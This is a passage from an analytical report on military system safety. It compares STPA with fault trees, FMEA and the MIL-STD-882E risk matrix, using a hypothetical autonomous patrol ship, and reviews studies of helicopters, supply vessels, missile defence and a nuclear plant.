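The second analysis found a flaw in R-1. In fog, the camera would detect nothing even with a boat ahead, and R-1 would then let the software ignore the echo. The revised R-1 lets the software use the camera to rule out a vessel only when visibility is good enough for the camera to detect one. The fog scenario gets its own child record.

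The camera does not reduce the required software work, but it might change who has the authority to accept the risk. If evidence eventually supported a probability of Remote, the risk would be Serious, and an official at program executive officer level would decide whether to accept it. The U.S. Navy has named an interim portfolio acquisition executive for maritime programs, who would presumably make that decision for a patrol ship.

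Nobody in this process represents the fishermen, because the user representative acts for the people ashore who use the ship. The officials should therefore know whether anyone has asked the local fishing fleet how its boats appear on radar.

### From scenarios to tests

Montes (2016) argues in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* that developmental testing evaluates safety the same way as performance, by isolating components and checking their reliability. This works poorly for accidents that depend on how the parts interact. The standard shares some of this bias. Task 401, which covers safety verification, requires testers to consider "induced or simulated failures". A tester could disconnect the patrol ship's radar, cut its satellite link and jam its rudder without reproducing the clutter accident, in which no component fails. Abrecht found a related weakness in trials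 of the supply vessel's control processors. The trials had made the processors fail one at a time while the vessel was almost stationary.

A loss scenario already contains most of a test case:

| Part of the scenario | Part of the test | Patrol ship example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Conditions to create | An unoccupied wooden boat in a swell that hides it on every second or third radar sweep |
| Process model flaw | Data to record | What the software's list and the supervisor's display show during the approach |
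| Unsafe control action | Behaviour to look for | The ship holds its speed and course |
| Requirement | Pass criterion | The software lists a possible vessel 600 metres away and slows the ship, which starts to stop or turn before it is 250 metres from the boat |

The second row matters because a ship can avoid a collision by luck. If a current carries it clear, the software may never have detected anything, but testers who recorded only the distance between the two vessels would still count the run as a success.

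Testers then run the test in 12 combinations of conditions: three heights of swell, clear air or fog, and a working or broken satellite link. In the highest swell, the radar might not detect the boat until it is 400 metres away. R-4 then limits the ship to about 4.3 metres a second, and the test should check that the ship has slowed to that speed before the boat appears.

Twelve successful runs would show that the measures work in those conditions, but would not establish how likely the ship is to miss a boat. Even if all the runs were equivalent, 12 passes out of 12 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of about one boat in five.

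Where sea tests are not feasible, Task 401 allows laboratory tests and simulations, which can cover many more combinations. Researchers on automated driving also take this approach. According to *UniSTPA* (2025), Khastgir and colleagues extended STPA to generate test scenarios for automated vehicles. But a simulator can contain the same mistake as the software. If the simulator's programmers also assumed that every weak, intermittent echo comes from water, the simulated boats will all have strong echoes and the ship will pass every test. The patrol ship's simulator therefore needs radar recordings of real wooden boats.

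Montes also treats testing as a source of hazards, because it is the first time a design goes into real operation. The thesis adds a test stage between design and field use to Leveson's model of an organization, and extends STPA's guidance on how people make decisions. It then applies STPA to a US Air Force flight test project, compares the result with traditional safety planning, and surveys test professionals about STPA's usefulness.

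On the patrol ship, a trial might add a safety boat whose crew can stop the ship by radio. The crew becomes another controller, and they and the supervisor ashore may each wait for the other to act. The safety boat could also spoil the test, because its metal hull gives a strong echo. The ship may slow down for the safety boat and appear to have detected the wooden one. An analyst who draws a separate control structure for the trial has a good chance of noticing both problems. These findings can be used in Task 303, under which the contractor helps to identify the hazards of each test event and any extra precautions.

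### Will the standards absorb STPA?

A program can do all this under the present standard, but only if its buyer thinks to ask for it. A new edition could make the approach routine. The Department of Defense chartered a working group in 2021 to decide whether to revise MIL-STD-882E or replace it with a standard written outside government, since the law requires federal agencies to use outside standards where this is lawful and practical. According to Hales, the group judged its 31 candidates by ten requirements, all of which a replacement had to meet:

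- Its hazard analyses address hardware, software and people.
- It applies to every type of defence system.
- It has a compatible risk matrix and requires formal risk acceptance.
- It sets out what a hazard record must contain.
- It explains the safety process in steps.
- It includes an order of precedence for mitigations.
- It builds safety into the development process.
- A contract can make its text binding as written.
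- The department can take part in updates and add its own guidance.
- A licensing agreement for its use already exists.

The group evaluated only one candidate in full, GEIA-STD-0010. It rejected that standard partly because it gave too little guidance on analysing hardware, software and people, and because its text was not contractually binding. A standard for STPA alone would also fail, because STPA has no risk matrix or acceptance rule. STPA is therefore more likely to be added to the military standard as a recommended technique than to replace it.

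The department's standardization council was not ready to decide, and in March 2023 it told the group to ask outside standards bodies what they could offer and to look for gaps in MIL-STD-882E. The group expected the gap analysis to take two or three months. By October 2024, when DeLuca and Vega reported the 62 gaps, the group had scheduled six review meetings but had not sent the request to the standards bodies. If the council approves a revision, the changes will come in increments, first in revision F and then in revision G. DeLuca and Vega do not list the gaps, so it is unclear whether any concern accidents without failures.

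The work appears unfinished. The Department of Defense still listed the group as updating the standard in November 2025, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a commercial catalogue entry, showed Change 1 as the current version in June 2026. When revision F comes, a small change to Task 401 would help more than a general endorsement of STPA. The task, which includes tests of induced failures, could also require tests of hazardous situations in which every component works.

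Another possible route is IEC 63187, an international standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Hales gives the title of its first part as *Systems Engineering – System Safety – Complex Systems and Defence Applications*. As the title suggests, the standard treats safety as part of systems engineering, the discipline of turning a needed capability into a working system. This should suit STPA, which also starts from the whole system and produces requirements for its parts.

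IEC representatives presented the document to the US working group in April 2023. Hales records no decision on it, and DeLuca and Vega do not mention it. Hales dates the document 2022, but that could be the date of a draft, so a buyer should confirm with the IEC that an approved edition exists before citing it in a contract.

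## The dispute over probability

The hazard record for the patrol ship's clutter scenario still has no entry for the probability that the ship will run down a small boat. MIL-STD-882E requires a probability level before an official accepts the risk, but Leveson calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Some of Leveson's colleagues would replace the probability level with a score for how well a program controls each hazard. The choice matters because the probability level helps determine how senior the official who accepts the risk must be.

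### Leveson's case against likelihood

Leveson's argument rests on four premises, and some of them support the conclusion better than others.

**New designs lack history.** Buyers usually commission a new system because the existing ones no longer suit them, so past records come from different machines. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021) gives the example of the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Boeing predicted 10 million flight hours between battery failures, but two batteries caught fire within 52,000 hours.

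Leveson is right that software does not wear out, but this does not rule out assigning probabilities to its failures. A rule for filtering out clutter is predictable, but the echoes that reach it are not, so the rate at which it deletes real boats in a particular fishing ground is a probability. However, nobody will measure that rate unless they already suspect that the rule deletes boats.

Leveson argues that systems tend to drift towards higher risk as their users and surroundings change. A collision rate based on summer patrols could be badly wrong in winter. Such changes are a problem for every kind of assessment, however, because a safeguard that seems strong today can weaken.

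Leveson draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to argue that people estimate risk badly. People tend to judge an event unlikely if they cannot easily imagine how it would happen, and they often stop looking for causes once they have found one. Both habits would make it easy to rate the clutter accident as Improbable.

Incentives make these errors worse. Gregorian and Yoo interviewed 23 specialists in defence risk management, who described a culture of "pencil-whipping", or filling in risk forms without intending to reduce the risk. Some presenters prepared briefings to "make the boss happy".

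Together, the premises make a good case against assigning a probability to a software flaw that nobody has found, but they do not rule out every probability in a hazard record.

### How a matrix can misrank risks

Even accurate estimates can come out of a risk matrix in the wrong order, because each cell covers a wide range of severities and probabilities. Here are two invented hazards, both on an empty ship, scored with the standard's own tables:

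| Hazard | Loss | Chance per year | Average loss per year | Code | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seawater ruins the engine | $1 million | 1 in 100 | $10,000 | 2B | High |
| The ship sinks in a storm | $50 million | 9 in 10,000 | $45,000 | 1D | Serious |

The expected loss from the sinking is four and a half times that from the ruined engine, but the matrix assigns the engine risk to the more senior official. This ranking would be even harder to justify for anyone especially averse to very large losses.

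The risk analyst Tony Cox set out the general problem in a 2008 article, "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" Julian Talbot (2018), who considers matrices useful in risk workshops, summarises Cox's objections. A matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Cox's worst case arises when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain it with a matrix of four cells. Hazards low on both scales are Low, those high on both are High, and the rest are Medium. Suppose each scale runs from 0 to 1 and divides at 0.5, and that every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity:

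- A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65. The matrix rates it Medium, and its risk is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065.
- A hazard with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.4. The matrix rates it Low, and its risk is 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14.

With these figures, every hazard rated Medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated Low, so a manager who fixed the Medium hazards first would do worse than one who chose at random. The pattern is realistic because safety work tends to make the most severe events rare.

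Vatanpour and colleagues then tested a larger matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's worst case requires. The Low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix still correctly separated Low infections from Medium ones. The misranking appeared only after the researchers added four artificial hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. They recommend keeping the matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them.

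The standard's matrix also passes one of the basic tests that Cox proposed. The test, according to eight2late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), a blog post on Cox's theorem, is that every risk in the highest category should be larger than every risk in the lowest. With the standard's dollar limits and example probabilities, every High risk has an average loss of at least $10,000, and no Low risk reaches $1,000. The middle is much less reliable, since Medium covers average losses from almost nothing to nearly $100,000. That matters because the boundary between Medium and Serious is where a decision passes from the program manager to someone outside the program.

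### Why officials still want a number

An acquisition executive with money for only one safety improvement this year may have to choose between a ship's radar, a helicopter's gearbox and a missile's fuse. Lists of loss scenarios for all three would show how each might kill somebody, but not which is most likely to. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends the matrix as a screening tool to help decide which issues need treatment first. Some of Gregorian and Yoo's interviewees also valued it because everybody understands it and it draws senior officials' attention to the largest risks.

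Some rates can also be measured or calculated. Leveson accepts that engineers can compute how much redundancy reduces the likelihood of a critical hardware failure. The 787 fires occurred at a measured rate of one in 26,000 flight hours. With only two events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one in 7,200 hours to one in 215,000, but even the lowest rate in that interval is more than 40 times Boeing's prediction. The case supports Leveson's distrust of predicted rates, but the size of Boeing's error is known only because the actual rate was measured.

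### Strength of controls

Leveson's alternative is to judge likelihood by the strength of the controls that a program could apply to each cause of a hazard. One possible ranking, from strongest to weakest, is:

1. The design can eliminate the cause, with high assurance.
2. The design can make the cause less common or control it.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause and limit its effects.
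4. Only training and procedures are available.

An engineer can apply this ranking before a detailed design exists, when changes are still cheap. It also directs attention to what the program can do about a hazard. Leveson used a more elaborate version for NASA, which was comparing hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions. Experts rated how effective, costly and difficult each mitigation would be, and a computer combined their ratings with hazard severity to rank the designs. Flight history could not have provided a basis for this ranking, because the missions and much of the technology were new.

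Leveson concedes that four ranks may be too simple and that some ratings will depend on engineering judgement. The proposal also assumes that stronger kinds of control make accidents less likely. That seems right on average, but a badly designed filter can protect fewer people than a well-trained crew. In 2019 Leveson used the strength of controls to estimate likelihood, but in 2026 Leveson defined risk itself by the power of the controls, with no reference to probability.

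### Gregorian and Yoo's matrix

Gregorian and Yoo, two US military officers whose thesis Leveson supervised, turned the idea into a scoring system that fits the standard's matrix. They give each safety measure for a loss scenario a score:

| Kind of measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Reduces the cause through design | 3 |
| Detects the cause and triggers a response, automatic or human | 2 |
| Training and procedures | 1 |
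| None | 0 |

The scores for different kinds of measure add up, but a second measure of the same kind earns nothing. Two design changes therefore score 3, not 6. Gregorian and Yoo argue that quality matters more than quantity, and that any figure for the benefit of a repeat would be a guess. If a measure or combination of measures removes the cause altogether, the scenario counts as Eliminated. Otherwise the total replaces the probability estimate:

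| Total score | Probability level | Risk level if somebody could die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Frequent | High |
| 1 | Probable | High |
| 2–3 | Occasional | High |
| 4–5 | Remote | Serious |
| 6 | Improbable | Medium |

The method's developers added the probability levels to comply with MIL-STD-882E, but they would prefer to treat the score as a measure in its own right.

Severity can also change. Experts rate how severe the outcome would be with each measure in place, and the analyst averages the ratings and rounds towards the more severe category. To discourage gaming, the people who score the measures should not also rate severity.

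Gregorian and Yoo tried the method on a hypothetical military helicopter that could fly with or without a pilot. Assuming that the program would adopt every recommended measure, they classed 30 of 67 loss scenarios as Eliminated. They also tested a version that groups the scenarios into 39 narrower hazards, and they prefer this version for presenting risks to managers. They did not compare either version with a conventional risk assessment of the same aircraft.

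Yoo and Gregorian call the method more objective than estimating probability, but their own results cast doubt on this. The thesis classes 30 scenarios as Eliminated. *Leveraging STPA to Create an Improved Risk Matrix* (Yoo and Gregorian, 2021), a slide presentation from the same year, no longer classes seven of them that way. In one of the seven, an overloaded pilot fails to notice the helicopter drifting towards another aircraft in formation, and the slides put this scenario at the level that corresponds to Remote. If the scale's two inventors can place the same scenario in both categories, other users will probably disagree at least as much.

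### Scoring the clutter scenario

The patrol ship's engineers propose a design change that would make the ship treat weak echoes as possible vessels and slow down for them. They would also fit an infrared camera that can stop the engines, which counts as detection with a response. They would train supervisors ashore to recognise small boats on the infrared picture. Severity stays at Catastrophic in this table.

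| Measures adopted | Score | Code | Risk level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design change alone | 3 | 1C | High | Acquisition executive |
| Camera and training, no design change | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1C | High | Acquisition executive |
| Design change and camera | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1D | Serious | Official at program executive officer level |
| Design change, camera and training | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 1E | Medium | Program manager |

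The last step is hard to defend. Because of a training course alone, a senior official no longer has to make the decision and the user representative no longer has to agree formally. The step also assumes a large reduction in actual collisions. If the design change and the camera reduced the chance of a fatal collision to 1 in 5,000 a year, the risk would be Remote. Improbable means less than 1 in a million, so the trained supervisors would have to prevent more than 199 of every 200 remaining collisions. These would be the hardest cases, in which both the software and the camera had already failed to detect the boat, and the supervisors would be looking at a picture from the same camera.

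Gregorian and Yoo could reply that a score of 6 means only that the program has used every available kind of protection. That would be a fair use of the score, but "Improbable" would then be a misleading label for it.

The tie at 3 is also a problem because MIL-STD-882E puts design changes well above warnings and procedures, yet detection combined with training earns as much as a design change. One argument for the tie is that an automatic camera backed by alert supervisors might protect more people than a small adjustment to the filter. But the score cannot show which is better, because any design change that helps at all earns 3.

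Averaging the severities could lower the risk level even without training. Experts might rate the severity 1 after the design change, because a collision would still kill people, but 3 for the camera, because it would slow the ship enough to cause only minor injuries. The average is 2, or Critical. With a score of 5, the code becomes 2D, which is Medium, and the program manager can again accept the risk. But if the camera misses a boat at night, the ship will still hit it at full speed and kill people.

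The score is still useful to engineers. A score of 1 means that a scenario relies entirely on training, so the program should look for a design change. But a program should not use the score to choose the official who signs, at least until someone has checked it against accident data.

### Other ways to rank STPA results

A large analysis also needs a ranking for a more ordinary reason, which is that nobody can work on hundreds of unsafe control actions at once. El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, had 318 of them from a study of electric air taxis with the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Their method has three steps:

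1. Analysts rate severity from 1 to 20 and multiply it by the controller's rank in the control structure. The regulator, at the top, gets 6, and the aircraft's commander, at the bottom, gets 1.
2. Aviation experts score each unsafe control action on five factors, including how hard it is to detect and whether existing regulations already prevent it.
3. A computer changes the experts' scores at random by up to 10%, repeats this 1,000 times, and records how much the ranking moves.

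A matrix then combined the analysts' and experts' results and placed 110 of the 318 in the high-priority group.

Multiplying by the controller's rank can give a less harmful error a higher score than a deadly one. A commander's request to land, made too late in poor visibility, could kill everyone aboard, but it scores 20 × 1 = 20. A regulator's approval of a scheduled flight, given too late, scores 4 × 6 = 24, although at worst it disrupts the flight. The experts ranked the late landing request far higher, which partly corrects the problem. On the patrol ship, the navigation software would have the lowest rank even though it steers the ship into the boat.

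The random changes are also less helpful than El Badaoui and colleagues suggest. Two experts ranked the same pair of unsafe control actions in opposite orders. Changing each score by up to 10% shows whether a ranking is fragile, but it cannot show which expert is right or correct a mistake both made. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) uses the same three components and also ranks safety requirements.

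*Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and Wang, 2026) describes another option, which combines STPA with the car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment. That method rates severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in the dangerous situation) and how easily people can avoid the harm. Rating exposure separately would suit the patrol ship, because boat traffic is easier to measure than the software's mistakes.

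A buyer who works down any priority list from the top can miss the largest overall reduction in risk. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that this can happen when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. Overlapping benefits cause a similar problem. Suppose that, out of 100 dangerous encounters, the camera prevents 60 collisions, an infrared display ashore prevents 50, and a lower speed limit prevents 30. A buyer who can afford two measures and follows the ranking would choose the camera and the display. But both rely on infrared, so the display might only detect boats that the camera also detects, and the total would stay at 60. If 25 of the 30 collisions prevented by the speed limit are in fog and would be missed by the camera, the camera and the speed limit together prevent 85.

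### How much testing a probability needs

A program that needs a measured rate of fatal collisions for the patrol ship can calculate how long the ship must sail without one. If fatal collisions happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). The program can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ if that chance is 5% or less, which requires at least ln(20) ÷ λ hours, or about 3 ÷ λ.

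| Claimed rate of fatal collisions | Hours needed without one | Time for one ship sailing nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| Below 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| Below 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |

One fatal collision during the test would raise the requirement from about 3 ÷ λ to 4.7 ÷ λ. The last row is the rate Boeing predicted for its batteries.

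If the program measures probability per year, as in the fuel-hose example, supporting a rating of Remote requires about 3,000 ship-years without a fatal collision, and Improbable requires 3 million. No navy will collect that much evidence before a ship enters service. Under Gregorian and Yoo's scoring, a program could get an Improbable rating by adding a training course.

Staged encounters are quicker because testers don't have to wait for a boat to appear. If the ship detects an unoccupied wooden boat in all of 3,000 approaches, the program can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. But if the ship meets 200 such boats a year on a collision course, that evidence still allows for up to one collision every five years, which is classed as Frequent. Supporting a claim of Remote would take 600,000 successful approaches. Simulation could supply that many, but they would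 count as evidence only if the simulated echoes behaved like real ones.

Testing is much better at exposing a bad design. If the clutter rule deletes one boat in ten, 30 approaches have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. A short trial with the right boat in the right swell would therefore probably have caught the original flaw, and testers can use STPA to identify which boat and swell to try.

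The probability entry should state what the evidence supports, such as "fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 approaches, at 95% confidence, with software release 1.1 in a swell of up to two metres", and how many boats the ship is likely to meet. The strength of the controls should be recorded beside it but not converted into a probability. If the software changes, the program must either justify carrying over the old test results or start counting again.

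## What comparisons of the methods have found

The argument for adding STPA to a military safety program is that it finds dangers that fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) miss. Researchers have tested the method on a US Army helicopter, a group of Navy support vessels and the US missile defence network. Leveson took part in the helicopter study, supervised the vessel study and is the source for most of what follows about missile defence.

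### The Black Hawk's warning system

The UH-60MU was an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass the pilots' commands to the rotors. Its warning system could give the crew more than 200 warnings, cautions and advisories. In *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016) applied STPA only to the alerts for the electrical system and the flight controls, because they lacked the resources to cover the rest. Five of the six authors, including Leveson, were at MIT.

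The paper compares its results with a 2005 hazard assessment and a January 2012 safety report, both by the manufacturer, Sikorsky. Sikorsky's engineers had worked separately, following the military standard and ARP 4761, a guide to safety assessment for civil aircraft. The paper gives the military standard as MIL-STD-882E, but that revision came out four months after Sikorsky's report, so the engineers presumably used an earlier one.

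STPA produced 126 unsafe control actions:

| Where the unsafe command occurs | Electrical system | Flight controls |
|---|---|---|
| Between the crew and the cockpit controls | 24 | 44 |
| Between the cockpit software and the automatic controls | None listed | 24 |
| Between the automatic controls and the aircraft | 10 | 24 |

More than half of these (68) involve the crew. Sikorsky's hazard assessment had mostly treated the crew as people who would correct failures.

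According to Abrecht and colleagues, STPA covered every hazard that Sikorsky had rated marginal or worse for the two subsystems, and found many more. In one of the new scenarios, the batteries are the helicopter's only source of power, and the crew has to switch off equipment to make them last until landing. The manuals told crews to disconnect unnecessary equipment but did not say which items used the most power.

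Another scenario concerns ice on the rotor blades. Sikorsky had recorded that chafing damage could stop the auxiliary power unit from starting, which would leave the de-icing system short of power if a main generator had also failed. STPA added a case in which the auxiliary unit works but the crew doesn't start it, because they acknowledge the generator warning before there is any ice and don't connect the warning with the ice that forms later.

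These examples are convincing because an engineer can check them against the manual and the design without trusting the people who found them. The claim about totals is harder to assess because the paper does not report how many hazards Sikorsky listed or how many of the 126 were new. It also states that a one-to-one comparison is impossible because the analyses differ in level of detail.

The claim that STPA found everything Sikorsky found also depends on what counts as a match. Sikorsky listed specific failures, such as a broken piston nut. In one STPA scenario, the hardware of the flight control computers has failed or is working poorly, with no further detail. If a general entry like that counts as finding a specific fault, STPA will rarely miss one, but a mechanic would need Sikorsky's findings to know which nut to inspect.

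Leveson later went further and wrote that STPA had found "relatively likely" scenarios for all the failures that Sikorsky had dismissed as improbable. That claim is hard to reconcile with Leveson's own rejection of likelihood estimates. The scenarios give good reason to doubt Sikorsky's ratings, but they do not show what the ratings should have been.

### Supply vessels that follow a target

The Navy's offshore supply vessels use dynamic positioning to escort other vessels. A computer controls the engines, rudders and thrusters to hold a position. In target-follow mode, it holds a position relative to a moving vessel, which it tracks with a sensor aimed at reflectors on that vessel. Abrecht found 46 unsafe control actions in this system and derived 37 safety constraints and 171 recommended requirements from them. Other teams had already analysed the system with a fault tree and an FMEA.

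In the fault tree for automatic operation, a collision requires three events: a hardware or software failure misdirects the vessel, the vessel turns towards an object, and the operator fails to prevent the collision. The tree gives the second event a probability of 0.5 and the third a probability of 0.015. If a misdirecting failure has probability *p*, a collision therefore has probability *p* × 0.5 × 0.015, or 0.0075*p*.

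Abrecht objects to the 0.015 probability of operator failure because the crew has to reset the alarm thresholds by hand as the distance to the other vessel changes, and a busy crew may forget. The alarm might then sound too late for anyone to act. If this raised the probability of operator failure to 0.5 (an invented figure), a collision would be 33 times as likely. The fault tree could include the higher figure, but only if the analysts had thought of the crew forgetting to reset the thresholds.

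The FMEA had the same weakness as the trials of the control processors, which kept the vessel almost stationary because they were meant to certify the system for ordinary use. The vessel held its position and heading whichever of its three signal processing units failed, so the failure seemed harmless. But each unit serves its own set of machinery, and losing the first one disables a thruster, a main engine and a rudder. A vessel that lost that machinery while turning close to another vessel might not be able to stay clear.

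This is the study's most useful finding, but it involves a component failure, so it is not an example of an accident in which every component works. The FMEA had identified the failure but tested it in the wrong conditions. An FMEA that covered each mode of operation separately could have found the same problem. STPA's advantage is that each unsafe control action specifies a context, which prompts the analyst to consider what the vessel is doing at the time. Abrecht inferred the danger from the wiring and does not describe a trial that confirmed it.

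The thesis also analyses a collision between two of the vessels during a test. One was following the other through a turn at 12 knots when its sensor falsely reported that the lead vessel had instantly rotated 37 degrees. The software filtered out sudden jumps in several kinds of data but not in relative heading, because its designers had not expected them there. The following vessel steered towards the lead vessel. Both operators took manual control within a second of each other, 19 seconds after the false reading, but the vessels still touched 46 seconds later.

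The accident does not fit the fault tree, which attributes the last event to operators who fail to notice the problem or act on it, because these operators did notice and did act. However, the full account is not public and Abrecht changed or invented some details, so it is safer to treat the case as an illustration than as data.

It was not a successful prediction by STPA either. In her lecture slides *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson mentions two collisions during testing. One was probably the accident of late July 2014. *Systems theoretic accident analysis of an offshore supply vessel collision* (Mackovjak, 2016) compares its analysis of that accident with the Navy's own root cause analysis. Abrecht finished the STPA almost two years after the accident, and an analyst who already knows how two vessels collided can more easily list the ways they could collide.

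### The collision with a submarine

As evidence for STPA, Leveson wrote in a 2019 article that the Navy had ignored the STPA results when it put a vessel into operation, and that within two months the vessel hit a nuclear submarine and caused extensive damage. In the article, she says the accident "sounds like" a scenario STPA had identified. In her slides, she states without qualification that the team had found the scenario. She also quotes the reason given for not acting on the findings: "We've used PRA for 40 years and it works just fine." PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes quantified fault trees.

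Leveson does not name either vessel. The best match is the collision of the ballistic missile submarine USS *Louisiana* with the support vessel USNS *Eagleview* on 18 August 2016, about three months after Abrecht submitted the thesis. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Investigating Submarine-OSV Collision* (2016) describes the *Eagleview* as a modified offshore supply vessel that the contractor Hornbeck Offshore ran for the Navy.

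The official statement, *USS Louisiana Collision at Sea* (Submarine Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet, 2016), reports that the two vessels were on routine operations off Washington state, that nobody was hurt, and that both returned to port under their own power. It gives no cause. The submarine force led the investigation, but the Navy does not appear to have published the findings.

*Submarine Louisiana collision under investigation* (Navy Times, 2016) reports, citing a spokeswoman, that the damage was on the *Eagleview*'s port side near the stern and the *Louisiana*'s starboard side near the bow. That would fit two vessels travelling side by side, as they would during an escort, with the *Eagleview* slightly ahead, but it would also fit some other approaches. The damage does not show whether a computer or a person was steering.

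The reported dates do not clearly fit Leveson's account. We Are The Mighty's *Collision at sea sidelines US Navy mine sweeper and nuclear submarine* reports that the Navy bought the *Eagleview* and its sister ships in 2015, and Abrecht said the system was already in the field by May 2016. Leveson may mean two months after the start of a particular kind of operation, or may be referring to another collision.

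Even if the match is right, a resemblance between the accident and one of the scenarios would be weak evidence that STPA had found the cause. The analysis included entries so general that most collisions would resemble at least one of them, such as a processing unit failing to carry out a command needed to avoid a collision. If the chance of a resemblance were 100% when STPA had found the true cause and 90% when it had missed it, observing one would raise the odds that STPA had found the cause by a factor of only 1.1.

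A strong case would require the vessel's logs, showing its mode and sensor readings, the particular scenario, dated before the accident, and a reason to think that one of the 171 recommendations would have prevented the collision. The Navy may have this evidence. Until it releases the investigation, the public record supports only a narrower criticism, that the Navy had a list of possible collision causes and, by Leveson's account, did not act on it.

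### Inadvertent launch and a nuclear plant

The missile defence study examined how the US system could launch an interceptor by accident. The system connects land and sea radars, a command network, fire control software and the interceptors. Leveson dates the work to 2005, and Pereira, Lee and Howard described it in a 2006 conference paper. Just before deployment and field testing, two people who did not know the system spent five months on the analysis. They found so many paths to an accidental launch that deployment slipped by six months.

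In one scenario, an operator enters a legal but unexpected instruction just as the radars detect a potential threat that is actually harmless. The software could then enable an interceptor to fire at it. In other scenarios, commands arrive at unlucky times, or the system treats simulator data as real.

Leveson's slides do not include a count of the paths or a comparison with another method. The evidence that the paths were important is the six-month delay in deployment, which a program would not normally accept for trivial findings. That is better evidence than a long list of scenarios, but it comes from Leveson's own summary, and it cannot show that a fault tree team with five months and the same access would have found less.

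A test by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, was better designed. According to Leveson, EPRI gave several teams the same design for a nuclear plant's safety system. Expert teams applied fault trees, event trees, FMEA and other established methods, while two students spent two weeks on STPA. After the teams submitted their results, EPRI told them that a serious event had already occurred at a plant with that design. Only the STPA team had found the scenario.

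Here the analysts did not know the answer, and a real event showed who was right, but it was only one event. If five equally capable teams each used a different method and only one found the scenario, there would be a one-in-five chance that it was the STPA team even if the methods were equally good. Ten such tests would be far more informative.

### Evidence from outside the founding group

Leveson writes that hundreds of evaluations have compared STPA with traditional methods and that all found STPA better. A perfect record is hard to believe for any method, and studies from outside MIT have had more mixed results.

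McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, used STPA to plan flight tests at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The aircraft was a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. They identified 33 control actions and 73 unsafe control actions, and compared STPA with the hazard analysis that flight testers normally use.

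The team concluded that STPA had improved their knowledge of the aircraft, forced testers and designers to work together, and identified risks that they might otherwise have missed. Much of the benefit came from drawing the control structure. For example, the team had assumed that the Datalink Management Unit was a controller until the design engineers explained that it was only a network switch. However, the method took time to learn and apply, and it was difficult to use for identifying specific hardware and software failures.

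Studies in other industries have had similar results. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system. The two methods found nearly all the same types of hazard, but STPA found more of the software errors and FMEA found more of the component failures. This contradicts the stronger claim in the Black Hawk and supply vessel studies that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more.

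In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA but needed more time. The three methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use, although a study of 21 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner were not part of the group that developed STPA, but they have built software tools for it and so have a stake in the method.

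### How much the comparisons can show

| Study | Who applied STPA | Compared with | An outcome the analysts did not know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk | Mostly MIT researchers | Sikorsky's reports | No |
| Supply vessels | A student of Leveson's | Fault tree and FMEA by other teams | Possibly the submarine collision |
| Missile defence | Two people new to the system | Nothing | No |
| Nuclear plant | Two students | Several expert teams | Yes |
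| Scaled aircraft | Flight testers | Their usual hazard analysis | No |

Researchers who test their own method have reasons to work hard at it and to count its results generously. The Black Hawk team concentrated on two subsystems, while Sikorsky had to assess the whole aircraft, so some of the additional findings may be due to closer attention. Abrecht and colleagues describe no step to keep the analysts from reading Sikorsky's reports first, and no outside judge who compared the two sets of results without knowing which method produced which.

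Defenders of STPA can reply that a method's inventors are usually the first people to test it, and that researchers don't need to be blinded to confirm that a manual lacks a list of power consumption. This is a good defense of individual findings, but not of the claim that one method finds more than another, because that claim depends on what the researchers chose to count.

Counting findings is a poor way to compare the methods. An analyst can split one scenario into five by listing five reasons why a pilot did not see a warning. Some findings may describe events that could never happen or that the design already prevents. In a better comparison, engineers from neither team would judge which findings were real, which were new, and which led to a change in the design. The missile defence study comes closest to showing that findings led to a design change, because the program did change its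 plans.

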